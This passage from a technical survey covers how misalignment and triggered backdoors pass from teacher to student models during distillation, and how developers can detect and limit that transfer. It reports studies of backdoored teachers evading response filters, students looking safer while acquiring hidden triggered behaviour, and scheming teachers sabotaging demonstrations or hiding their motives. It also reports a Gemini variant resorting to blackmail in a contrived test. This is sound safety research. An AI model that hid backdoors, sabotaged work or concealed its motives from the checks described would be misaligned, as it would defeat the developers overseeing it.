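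The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses. The first two rows cover four Llama teachers, trained on medical advice, medical critique, sports advice and sports critique, whose students were tested in those four areas. The original Llama model gave misaligned responses 6.7% of the time in these tests. The other rows average over all twelve teachers and all twelve areas.

| Model | Training prompts | Teacher | Fine-tuned student | On-policy student | Full-distribution student |
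|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, four areas | Everyday | 83.3 | 57.6 | 67.2 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four areas | Mathematics | 83.3 | 25.6 | 24.5 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all areas | Everyday | 52.1 | 29.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, all areas | Everyday | 49.8 | 27.1 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B, all areas | Everyday | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.5 | 36.0 |

Keeping the teacher's text out of training gave no protection. In the first row, the on-policy student moved 79% of the way from the original model's rate to the teacher's, compared with 66% for the fine-tuned student. Across all areas, on-policy students were 10 to 12 points more misaligned than fine-tuned ones in every model family, and about as misaligned as students trained on the teacher's full distributions.

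Askin and colleagues suggest that on-policy training is so effective because the teacher guides the student on text it is likely to write. As the student changes, the teacher scores its new responses and pushes it further. This also makes the method good at passing on useful skills.

The students in the mathematics row trained on 7,500 competition problems with one response each, more than six times as many responses as the everyday prompts provided. They still picked up much less misalignment, probably because a harmful model and a harmless one would choose different words at only a few points in the solution to an equation. However, training only on mathematics raised the misalignment rate to 24.5%, more than three times the original rate.

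### Swapping the teacher and the text

In fine-tuning, the teacher supervises the student only through the text it writes, so we can't tell whether the text or the teacher caused a student's faults. Full-distribution distillation can separate these two causes, because one model can write the text while another supplies the target probabilities.

Askin and colleagues did this with two misaligned versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained on harmful medical tutoring and the other on misleading sports summaries. Both answered the same everyday prompts, and the researchers trained a student on each combination of text and teacher. The last five columns give the percentage of misaligned responses.

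| Teacher | Writer of the text | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutor | Medical tutor | 65.2 | 25.8 | 74.8 | 45.2 | 52.8 |
| Medical tutor | Sports summariser | 61.5 | 26.5 | 76.0 | 42.8 | 51.7 |
| Sports summariser | Medical tutor | 5.0 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 5.8 | 12.8 |
| Sports summariser | Sports summariser | 8.5 | 24.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 | 16.4 |

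Changing the writer moved the average by less than four points, while changing the teacher moved it by at least 35. The pattern across the four areas also varied with the teacher. Using text from another model family made little difference either. In a separate test with a Qwen teacher, 62.4% of the students' responses were misaligned when Qwen wrote the text, 59.9% when OLMo did and 58.9% when Llama did.

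The researchers conclude that the teacher determines which faults the student picks up and the data determines to what extent. The evidence for the data's role comes mainly from changing the prompts, as in the mathematics test. Changing the source of the answers had only a small effect.

Training on correct text didn't prevent the transfer. On 2,000 of the mathematics problems, students of misaligned Llama teachers reached 28.0% when they trained on the teacher's own solutions and 21.8% when they trained on the dataset's reference solutions. No misaligned model had written the reference solutions, so the only harmful influence was the teacher's probability for each possible next token. Replacing an untrusted teacher's text with trusted text therefore removes only a small part of the risk if the same teacher still supplies the probabilities.

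Some of this influence comes from words that never appear in the text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studied a preference for bears in a very small language model, using on-policy distillation on the teacher's most likely tokens. Removing the names of ten animals from the loss meant that much less of the preference passed to the student, but some still did. Leaving suspicious words out of the loss is therefore only a partial defence, and the developer has to know which words to leave out.

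### Filtering the student's responses

On-policy distillation might work by amplifying rare mistakes. An aligned student occasionally writes something harmful, the teacher scores it highly, and the student writes more of it. If so, filtering out the student's harmful responses would prevent this.

Askin and colleagues tried this by having Gemini-2.5-Flash check each response before the update, with the same limit of 60 for alignment and coherence. The filter removed 15% to 20% of the responses but had almost no effect on the result.

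| Model | Misaligned responses without the filter | Misaligned responses with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.8% |

Cloud and colleagues' theorem on subliminal learning helps explain this. Filtering out some of the student's responses changes which texts the two models are compared on, but not the teacher's probabilities for the remaining ones, so a small training step still can't move the student away from the teacher. This holds only when the student is trained on the teacher's full distributions. With single-token scores, the filter also affects which tokens receive a score, so it could in principle have helped.

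Hidden behaviour that depends on a trigger passes to the student in the same way. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, used teachers that behaved well unless a prompt contained a trigger. When a small share of the training prompts contained the trigger, on-policy students gave the harmful response to 89% of triggered prompts, compared with 53% to 62% for students trained by three conventional methods. Filtering harmful responses out of the student's text did not stop the transfer either. A defence that compares the teacher's probabilities for the original prompt and a reworded one reduced the rate to 15%, but it relies on the trigger being an uncommon word.

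Such a teacher can appear to improve the student. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, students became safer on ordinary harmful requests while they acquired the hidden behaviour. Limiting the size of the teacher's scores delayed the hidden behaviour in several settings but did not reliably prevent it.

### What an aligned teacher can repair

On-policy distillation transfers good behaviour just as readily. Askin and colleagues reversed their experiment, using misaligned students and the original chat model as the teacher. Fine-tuning, on-policy distillation and full-distribution distillation all brought misalignment back to about the original model's level. With full-distribution distillation, the Llama students' average misalignment fell from 75.3% to 0.4%.

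The teacher also had more influence than the training text, even when that text was openly harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples had misaligned the students. When the researchers then trained them on 800 of those same examples with the aligned model's probabilities as the target, misalignment fell to 3.3% in Llama and 0.4% in Qwen.

Repair worked better than corruption, since students of misaligned teachers never quite reached their teacher's average. Askin and colleagues suggest this is because the models had already gone through extensive safety training. The aligned teacher was also the model from which the student had been made, which may have helped. A developer who still has a trusted earlier version of a model can use it as the teacher, but the experiment doesn't show that an unrelated aligned teacher would work as well.

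An aligned teacher can help even when it is much weaker than its student, at least within one model family. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small models on general examples of honesty and had them score the responses of students with up to 70 billion parameters. They tested the students in a simulated trading firm, where teams of agents could trade on inside information and then lie about it. In one high-pressure condition, the share of runs in which a team kept lying under questioning fell from 80% to 3%. The scoring accounts for only part of this drop, because the students had first received ordinary honesty fine-tuning, which by itself roughly halved persistent lying across all conditions.

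### Comparing the score with the outcome

If the developer can check whether a response is right, that check can decide when to follow the teacher. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, call their version reward-aligned on-policy distillation. It first averages the token scores over the whole response:

G = (1/n) Σ [log p(xₜ) − log q(xₜ)]

where n is the number of tokens. G is positive if the teacher finds the response as a whole more probable than the student does. Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 under the student and 0.25, 0.8 and 0.75 under the teacher. The token scores are −0.69, 0 and +0.41, so G is about −0.10, and the update would on balance discourage the response.

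A program then checks the final answer. The method keeps the response if the answer is right and G is at least zero, or if the answer is wrong and G is at most zero. It discards the other responses, where the teacher would discourage a right answer or encourage a wrong one. Training on the remaining responses is ordinary on-policy distillation, with the token scores unchanged.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven mathematics tests or three coding tests.

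| Student | Before distillation | Ordinary on-policy | Reward-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 21.8 | 40.7 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 26.3 | 44.3 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics | 60.6 | 64.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, coding | 15.8 | 55.0 | 59.0 |

The check adds almost no computation because it reuses the student's responses and the teacher's scores. In the timed run, training took 4.5 hours instead of 4.4. Both halves of the rule seem to help. For the 8B student, discarding only the discouraged right answers raised accuracy from 44.3% to 45.3%, and discarding only the encouraged wrong answers raised it to 45.8%.

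The method discards 49% of responses in the Qwen3-8B run and 68% in the DeepSeek run, which doesn't mean that the teachers were wrong that often. The student usually assigns its own response a higher probability than the teacher does, because the student wrote it, and the score G was negative for more than 92% of responses in both runs. Wrong answers with a positive score can therefore make up only a few percent of all responses, and nearly nine in ten of the discarded responses must have been right answers with a negative score. The remaining responses are mostly wrong answers, which the student learns to avoid.

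The discarded responses also contain useful information. A student trained only on them reached 43.4%, just below ordinary on-policy distillation. The gains may also depend on the setting. In *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran the method with a different teacher, and it scored below ordinary on-policy distillation in five of six comparisons.

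All of these teachers were competent and well-meaning, so the results don't show how the check would perform against a harmful one. If a teacher encouraged every wrong answer and discouraged every right one, the rule would discard everything and leave the student unchanged. But the rule wouldn't catch a teacher whose harm doesn't affect the final answer. For example, if two programs both pass the tests and the teacher favours the one with a hidden security flaw, the rule can keep the flawed program, because it counts as "right" and has a positive score, and discard the safe one. Similarly, in the experiment with reference solutions, students became misaligned while training on mathematics that was entirely correct.

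### Teachers that fail some problems

More simply, the developer can use the outcome check to test the teacher, by having it solve each problem and trusting it less on the ones it fails. But a teacher that gets the final answer wrong may still give good guidance on most of the steps, so dropping those problems could waste useful training.

Ai and colleagues give these problems a reduced weight that depends on the student's response. They work in an offline setting, where the developer collects the student's responses and the teacher's scores once and reuses them throughout training. This is cheap, but it also means that the student meets the same bad guidance again and again. Their method, learnability weighting, has four steps:

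1. Sort the problems by whether the teacher solved them.
2. Train a copy of the student on the solved problems only.
3. Take each stored response to a failed problem and measure how much this training changed the log probability of its tokens.
4. Train the final student on everything, with a weight of 1 for solved problems and 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35 for failed ones.

A failed problem gets the highest weight if the training in step 2 made the student's response clearly more probable and raised its probability fairly evenly from start to finish. In the examples the researchers examined, such responses often contained complete solutions, while those with the lowest weight tended to stall or keep starting over.

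With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, changing the weight given to failed problems modestly affected scores on three mathematics tests.

| Weight for problems the teacher failed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same as for solved problems | 55.0% |
| Zero | 55.5% |
| Reduced, the same for all | 56.4% |
| Reduced, based on learnability | 57.1% |

Simply reducing the weight produced two-thirds of the gain. The more elaborate calculation added 0.7 points and about doubled the compute used for training, from 11 to 22 GPU hours, although the online methods in the comparison needed 36 to 48. A developer with little computing power could reasonably use a single reduced weight.

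This method protects less against a harmful teacher than reward-aligned distillation does. It checks the teacher's own answers, so a strategic teacher can get full weight by solving every problem correctly and still give harmful scores to the student's text. The model that sets the reduced weights has also learned from the teacher, so it isn't an independent check.

### Tasks with an outcome check

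Both methods need a program that can check whether an answer is right. Such programs exist for mathematics problems with a known final answer, programming tasks with tests, and formal proofs, where a proof checker can verify every step. But a correct final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound, and tests rarely cover security.

Medical advice, financial advice, tutoring, critique and summaries have no comparable check, and these are the tasks in which Askin and colleagues measured misalignment. A fluent, confident answer about stopping a medicine can cause harm that appears only weeks later, and no one may trace it back to the answer. The developer can have experts review a sample or use another language model as a judge. A model judge can replace the outcome check only if it is independent of the teacher, because a judge with the same faults would approve the responses that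 the teacher wrongly encourages.

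## Recognising during training that imitation is doing harm

A developer with an outcome check can also run it on the student at regular intervals during training. The training loss can't replace this check, because it falls whether the teacher is good or bad. The developer needs to plot the student's distance from the teacher together with its performance on a trusted signal. The warning sign is that the student keeps getting closer to the teacher while its performance on that signal gets worse.

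Suppose a student's error is 3 points higher because it lacks a skill the teacher has, and the teacher has a fault that would add 1 point if the student copied it fully. In each pass through the data, the student closes half of the remaining skill gap and picks up a tenth of the fault it has not yet copied.

| Passes through the data | Distance from the teacher | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
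| 1 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The curves diverge after the fifth pass. The best student is more than five times as far from the teacher as the final student, so a developer who chooses by loss alone will keep the wrong version. Reward also rose and then fell for the grid-world students that copied flipped actions.

### Teacher hacking

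For most language tasks, nobody can measure the true error, because the ideal distribution of answers can't be written down. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a third model, the oracle, to define the right answers. The oracle had 3 billion parameters, the teacher 800 million and the student 250 million.

In the main experiment, the oracle summarised 25,000 news articles, and both smaller models trained on its summaries. The teacher then summarised 200,000 articles, and the student trained for 50 passes on the teacher's full token probabilities for that text. Throughout, the researchers used held-out articles to measure the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle.

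The distance from the teacher kept falling, while the distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. The researchers call this teacher hacking. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would also match the teacher less well on new articles. The researchers don't give the exact pass at which the distance from the oracle starts to rise, but they report that it stays stable in runs of one to three passes.

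The effect depended on reusing the same text. When the teacher or the student wrote new responses for every batch, both distances fell throughout. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the data, and tested the idea in three ways:

- They used a half or a fifth as many articles, with two or five summaries of each, so that the dataset stayed the same size. The distance from the teacher hardly changed, but the distance from the oracle got worse.
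- They kept all the articles and had the teacher write two or three summaries of each. Both distances improved.
- They replaced part of the fixed data with new text from the student. With 10% new text, the distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising. With 50%, teacher hacking disappeared.

Teacher hacking also appeared in translation and instruction-following, and with other loss functions. In translation, however, less varied prompts made almost no difference. When the 800-million-parameter teacher taught a 77-million-parameter student, the distance from the teacher also rose slightly, which is ordinary overfitting rather than teacher hacking.

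The experiment also suggests a check for developers who have no trusted signal. The distance from the teacher followed a power law (a straight line on log-log axes) when training used fresh data, but with fixed data it deviated from that line when teacher hacking set in. For example, if the distance is 8 after one pass and 4 after four, it should be 2 after sixteen. A measured value of 3 would be a reason to pause training and investigate.

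Fresh data helped because this teacher approximated the oracle better than the student did. If the student starts closer to the oracle than the teacher is, every step towards the teacher can do harm, and fresh data only makes the student copy the teacher more completely. With a harmful teacher, the trusted curve may therefore get worse from the first checkpoint instead of improving first.

### When on-policy training collapses

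In on-policy distillation, the student trains on text it has just generated, but it can drift towards text that the teacher scores badly. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* compares a successful run with a failed one. In the successful run, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which its developers had made by further training the student's starting model with reinforcement learning. In the failed run, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without chat training. The table gives percentages on problems from three years of the AIME, a mathematics competition.

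| Model | Correct | Cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B, teacher | 39.3 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Its student, before | 20.9 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Its student, after | 37.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, teacher | 19.6 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Its student, before | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Its student, after | 5.4 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

The first student's success rate rose on 91% of the problems it could already sometimes solve, but the researchers found no problem that it could solve only after training. The second student learned to write without stopping, even though its loss settled as smoothly as the first student's and its accuracy rose. A developer would have noticed the failure only by tracking the length and repetitiveness of the responses.

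The developer could also have predicted the harm before training. The researchers ranked each untrained student's responses by the teacher's average token score and divided them into ten groups. With JustRL as the teacher, the higher-scoring groups were more often correct and also shorter. With Qwen3-4B, almost none of the responses were correct even in the top group, and the higher-scoring groups were longer, more repetitive and more often cut off. Two larger Qwen3 teachers showed a similar pattern. Reading the teacher's own answers would not have revealed this pattern, because Qwen3-4B almost never writes such text.

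Once it starts, the collapse can be fast. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) studied three other pairs of models. Within about 30 training steps, the share of responses cut off at the length limit rose to nearly 100%, the share with heavy repetition rose from almost zero to between 30% and 60%, and accuracy on held-out problems dropped sharply. The paper counted a response as repetitive if a standard compression program could shrink its last 10,000 characters more than tenfold, a check that takes little compute to run at every step.

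They attribute the collapse to a feedback loop. The teacher's scores favour repeated tokens throughout training, but at first these are too rare to matter. After the collapse, repeated tokens made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average scores were four to nine times those of other tokens. They therefore accounted for 63% to 79% of the total score, so most of the training signal encouraged more repetition. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports that length and repetition also rose in two larger models, Intern-S2-Preview, whose task scores still improved modestly, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose task scores fell.

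Sometimes the harm comes from a technical mismatch rather than the teacher's judgement. A language model ends a response with a special token, and Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, found that base models and chat models from the same family often favour different ones. Suppose the student ends a response with its own token, to which it gives a probability of 0.8. The teacher would probably stop there too, but it gives 0.9 to a different end token and 0.001 to the student's. The student's token then scores log(0.001/0.8), or −6.7, so training makes the student less likely to stop. Adding up each model's probabilities for all end tokens before scoring changes the score to about +0.12.

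This correction kept responses much closer to the teacher's length in Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Merely telling the program to accept either token as an ending did not help, because the student almost never produced the teacher's token. Yang and colleagues used the same two Qwen3 models as the failed AIME run but different training problems, so the mismatch may explain part of that collapse. It isn't the full explanation, since responses from another model, K2-Horizon, grew longer again late in training despite the correction.

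Leaving cut-off responses out of the loss also helped in the failed Qwen3 run. Average accuracy over four competitions rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about a tenth of the responses still contributed to training. Like reward-aligned filtering, this method keeps the teacher but removes responses where its scores are misleading. Luo, Chuang and colleagues instead mixed in complete, high-quality solutions and penalised the student for moving far from a reference model, which raised average accuracy by 7.2% over ordinary on-policy distillation.

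### A weak but honest teacher

A teacher may also be honest but know less than its student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced experiments that train a strong pretrained model on a weaker model's labels. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2 teacher recovered most of the performance it would have reached with human labels. The student did much less well on chess puzzles and on predicting human preferences, and it sometimes learned to imitate the weak model's errors.

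The student can beat its teacher when it can't easily fit the teacher's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses an inequality that expresses this:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is the disagreement between the student's answers and the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder that vanishes in the ideal case. Suppose the teacher mislabels 200 of 1,000 questions at random. A student that already understands the subject can learn what the task is and ignore the noise, so it disagrees with 20% of the labels and makes no errors. If it goes on to memorise every label, this closer agreement with the teacher reduces the misfit to zero but raises the student's error to 20%.

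If the teacher's mistakes follow a rule, such as answering yes whenever a question mentions a medicine, a strong student can learn the rule as easily as the task. The forum post *weak to strong generalization* argues that a strong enough student of a very weak teacher will eventually learn the teacher's errors anyway.

Two papers from 2025 support stopping training early. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that long training on weak labels leads the student to overfit them. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows in simplified networks that training on too much of the teacher's data can make a student forget a difficult skill it learned in pretraining. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that deleting incorrect labels is not enough, because it can lower the quality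 of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones.

The choice of test data also matters. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that the strong student often does worse than its weak teachers when the data distribution shifts. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines failures in the weak model's blind spots, which overall accuracy can hide. The developer should therefore plot the trusted curve separately for each kind of question, especially where the teacher is weak.

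Two proposed remedies rely more on the student. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trains a classifier to identify questions the student can already answer, and uses the student's own labels for those. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers with a systematic bias, and retrains the student on the examples where the student is most confident. Both need a trusted check, because a student that has learned the teacher's bias may be confident in its biased answers.

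A misaligned teacher is a harder case than an ignorant one because its errors are likely to follow a pattern. The closest evidence comes from Askin and colleagues, who found that repair worked better than corruption. They think this may be partly because their everyday prompts transmitted good behaviour more easily than bad. But their teachers and students were the same size and shared a base model, so the result doesn't show that a strong student would resist a weak, misaligned teacher.

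### Teachers altered to be hard to copy

A model's owner can also make copying fail on purpose. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines the aim with two conditions on accuracy:

student of the original − student of the altered version > δ

original teacher − altered teacher ≤ ε

Here δ is a large loss and ε a small one. That work rewrites the teacher's reasoning text, while Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, retrain the teacher itself. Their teacher learns to maximise

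task reward − β KL(altered‖original) + η KL(altered‖proxy)

The first term rewards right answers, and the second keeps the teacher close to its original behaviour. The proxy is a small model that stands in for the unknown student. A positive η rewards the teacher for text to which the proxy assigns low probability. Since a problem usually has many correct solutions, the teacher can shift probability towards correct solutions that a small model would hardly ever write. A negative η rewards text to which the proxy assigns high probability, which makes the teacher easier to learn from.

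The proxies had 1 billion parameters for Gemma and 0.6 billion for Qwen, and the students were larger models from the same families. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns show the student after on-policy distillation from the original teacher and after distillation from the altered one.

| Models and test | Original teacher | Altered teacher | Untrained student | Student of the original | Student of the altered |
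|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, mathematics | 63.9 | 64.9 | 41.3 | 49.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemma, common sense | 78.6 | 79.1 | 68.9 | 70.5 | 27.6 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 62.5 | 65.1 | 52.6 | 50.2 | 21.5 |
| Qwen, common sense | 83.7 | 83.9 | 74.4 | 74.0 | 26.3 |

In the first row, δ could be anything below 33 points, while the teacher improved by one point. The students often reached a correct intermediate answer, began checking it unnecessarily and changed it to a wrong one. When the researchers gave the teacher the same opening text, it kept the right answer 89% to 95% of the time. The damage also spread to subjects the researchers hadn't altered. After they altered a Gemma teacher only on mathematics, its student scored 8.8% on common-sense questions, while the teacher scored 78.0%.

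The student's distance from the teacher gives little warning that imitation is doing harm. On mathematics, the average KL divergence per token between the untrained Gemma student and its teacher rose only from 0.117 to 0.136 after the alteration, and for Qwen it hardly changed. A better check is how often a wrong response by the student has a lower distillation loss than a right one to the same problem, which means the wrong response matches the teacher better. Zhan and colleagues found that, on mathematics, the alteration raised this rate from 23% to 39% for Gemma and from 36% to 46% for Qwen.

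These figures are hard to interpret without the original teacher for comparison. The unaltered Qwen teacher's rate was almost as high as the altered Gemma's, and on a difficult knowledge test an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen teacher reached 66%. A high rate is a good reason not to use the teacher's scores for that task, but it isn't evidence of sabotage.

Students can also adapt. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) models distillation as a game in which the student gives more weight to the most valuable examples and the teacher suppresses the outputs that help students most. A defence tested only against students that give every example equal weight may therefore look stronger than it is.

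A student's developer has a simpler protection, which is to test the student regularly on trusted problems during training. The students in the table ended far below their starting accuracy, so any such test would have revealed the harm. The developer can then discard the run and go back to the student as it was before training, which still works. A teacher's owner who only wanted to cancel the benefit of copying would be harder to catch, because the student's accuracy on trusted problems would stay flat, as it also can when teacher and student are poorly matched.

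### What to plot and when to stop

These results suggest a procedure that adds little to the cost of training:

1. Before training, have the teacher score several hundred of the untrained student's responses to problems with known answers. If the highest-scoring responses are not more often correct, or are longer and more repetitive, don't use the scores. Check that both models end their responses with the same token.
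2. Set aside trusted problems that never enter training, grouped by subject and difficulty. Include some from outside the training subjects and some where the teacher is weak.
3. At every checkpoint, use held-out prompts to plot the distance from the teacher and the trusted performance of each group. Mark the untrained student's performance on the same plot.
4. Record the share of responses cut off at the length limit and the share with heavy repetition every few steps, since a collapse can take only about 30.
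5. If the teacher's text is fixed, stop after one to three passes or mix in newly written responses.
6. Stop when the distance from the teacher is still falling and trusted performance has clearly fallen at two checkpoints in a row. Stop at once if cut-offs or repetition jump. Go back to the checkpoint with the best trusted performance, not the one closest to the teacher.

The number of problems determines how large a fall in accuracy must be to be clear. With 1,000 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points for one checkpoint and at most about 2.2 for the difference between two, if the student's responses are sampled independently each time. A one-point fall could easily be chance, but a five-point fall probably isn't. With a group of 100 problems, the standard errors are about three times as large, so only large failures can be detected.

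This procedure can't detect harm that the trusted signal doesn't measure. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the trusted tests measure the missing skill but not the teacher's fault. The measured error then halves with every pass, so it never rises. After 20 passes it is almost zero, although the student has picked up 88% of the fault.

In one real example, students became safer on ordinary harmful requests while they acquired a hidden, triggered behaviour. A developer who tracked refusals and distance from the teacher would have seen both improve and had no reason to stop training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the attack used tampered training prompts as well as a tampered teacher, so it doesn't show that such behaviour arises by accident.

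## Testing the finished student and replacing a suspect teacher

Checks during training miss any harm that the trusted signal doesn't measure, so the developer has to test the student again after training. These tests matter most when the student will replace the teacher. For example, a company might suspect a capable model of misalignment but be unable to prove it. The company wants to transfer the model's skills, which came from a costly run of reinforcement learning, to a model it can trust.

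### Moving the skills into a sounder model

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a way to do this in his 2025 essay on distillation for Redwood Research. It has four steps:

1. Start from a weaker model that is very unlikely to be seriously misaligned. It can be as large as the suspect model, because the aim is not to save running costs.
2. Choose tasks that use the skills the developer needs.
3. Have the suspect model do the tasks, and filter out the examples in which it behaves badly. A cheap model could read everything and pass doubtful cases up to people.
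4. Train the weaker model to imitate the remaining examples.

The suspect model's base model, from before reinforcement learning, is a natural and inexpensive starting point. Greenblatt thinks it is reasonable to assume that a base model not much more powerful than those of 2025 has no coherent harmful aims.

He is hopeful mainly because the developer now controls the data. In the original training, the developer had to use whatever tasks produced the most capable model. Some of those tasks may have rewarded cheating, such as editing a test so that a broken program passes, and the habit could have grown into general scheming. Filtering out those runs would have been hard, because the model also learned real skills from them and training would have favoured whatever cheating the filter missed. Once the model has the skills, the developer can train it not to cheat on one set of tasks and distil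 from those tasks alone. The teacher may still be a schemer, but the student's training data contains little or no cheating, so the student may never become one.

Greenblatt also suggests, more speculatively, that a student that imitates a schemer might behave like a mixture of many possible schemers, all of which act alike on the training data. Some of these schemers would have worse strategies than the teacher, and the developer might catch those. But the student could also learn to predict the teacher so exactly that it copies the teacher's one strategy, including a rare act of sabotage.

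### Three ways the student can still go wrong

The filter may miss harmful examples because they are too subtle. For example, if the developer needs the student to do safety research, a scheming teacher could put small errors into its demonstrations. Greenblatt suggests questioning the student during training. The student starts out honest but too weak to notice the sabotage, and by the end it understands the sabotage but may lie about it. In between, there may be a period when it understands and still answers honestly. The developer can try to lengthen this period by putting the most suspicious examples last, training the student to be honest, and asking the questions in a format unlike the teacher's. Nobody has shown that such a period exists in practice, but if the student points out an example that people can then recognise as sabotage, that would be strong evidence against the teacher.

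The student can also become misaligned when every example is harmless. The examples carry a lot of information about the model that wrote them, and training on them may recreate that model's internal structure in the student. Starting the student from the teacher's own base model is the cheapest option, but it makes this more likely because hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same starting point.

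Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found something similar in a frontier developer's own training. They studied a version of Google's Gemini whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers. It was often confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, taking the answers from a different teacher removed both traits, while deleting the prompts did not. A developer with a second, trusted model should therefore try replacing the answers in suspicious examples with that model's answers before it tries deleting the examples. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* describes a simple way to reproduce this kind of transfer in a base model without access to a frontier developer's training system.

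Finally, whatever made the teacher misaligned may also make the student misaligned. If training tends to turn any sufficiently capable model into a schemer, then a student that acquires the teacher's abilities will become one too, even if its data is clean. Greenblatt considers this case "basically hopeless". Overall, he rates safety techniques based on distillation as mildly to moderately promising.

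### An argument that either outcome helps

Redwood Research's *The distillation double bind* (2026), by Westover and colleagues, argues that a developer can gain from distilling a suspect model without knowing whether its misalignment will transfer. If the misalignment transfers, the developer may get a misaligned student that is easier to expose than the teacher; otherwise, the student may be a capable and harmless replacement.

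When a student passes its tests, the developer can't tell whether it never inherited the teacher's misalignment or inherited it and hid it. This weakens the argument that a misaligned teacher seems to lose whether or not its misalignment transfers. Still, a teacher that hides its aims in every test might be exposed by a student that is worse at hiding them.

Partial transfer of the kind Konig and colleagues measured makes this worse. Suppose a teacher does something harmful in one task out of 1,000 and the student inherits 30% of that rate. The developer needs about 3,000 test tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the teacher misbehave at least once, and about 10,000 for the student. The student is harder to expose than the teacher, but it would still do harm about 300 times in a million tasks. The first half of the argument holds only if the student is worse at hiding its faults, and a lower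 rate of misbehaviour makes those faults harder to find.

The student may also inherit the teacher's habit of hiding its motives. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) used as its teacher a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes to make up reasons for breaking a rule against them. Ordinary Qwen3.5-9B students trained on its reasoning and answers learned to rationalise in the same way. This could happen even when the training data contained only dilemmas in which either choice was allowed. The habit also passed to a Gemma and a Llama model, so choosing a student from another model family doesn't rule it out. A developer who checks such a student's reasoning for its real motive may find a plausible excuse instead.

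A sound teacher might also produce a student that looks misaligned. In the comments at Redwood Research, a reader asked how much a misaligned student reveals about its teacher, and was told that an aligned teacher seems pretty unlikely to produce one. The strength of the evidence depends on how unlikely that is. Suppose the developer starts with a 10% probability that the teacher is misaligned, and a misaligned teacher produces a visibly misaligned student 40% of the time. If sound teachers do so 2% of the time, seeing such a student raises the probability to 69%. If they do so 10% of the time, it rises only to 31%. A student that doesn't look misaligned lowers the probability to between 6% and 7% in both cases, which is hardly enough to clear the teacher.

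The false alarm rate also depends on the test. In Dang and colleagues' one-turn test, even students of harmless teachers chose destructive actions more often than before distillation. A developer can estimate this effect by distilling a trusted model on the same prompts and giving that student the same test.

The replacement also has to be capable. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* trained several models on other models' answers to general chat prompts, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four tests. The students mostly kept their scores on following instructions and on multiple-choice questions, but some did much worse on hard mathematics. Qwen models got worse even when the answers came from the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Scores probably fell because the students adopted an unfamiliar style of reasoning. A little training on answers the student wrote before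 distillation usually restored most of its performance.

This repair is convenient because the data come from a model the developer already trusted. However, it restores what the student could already do, and a student that replaces the teacher also needs the skills it was supposed to learn from the teacher. The developer has to check that the student still has those skills after the repair.

### Leaving a suppressed ability behind

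The best evidence that distillation can transfer some of a teacher's abilities without the others comes from unlearning, which means training a model to lose an ability. Ordinary unlearning mostly hides the ability, and a few steps of fine-tuning on the right data bring it back.

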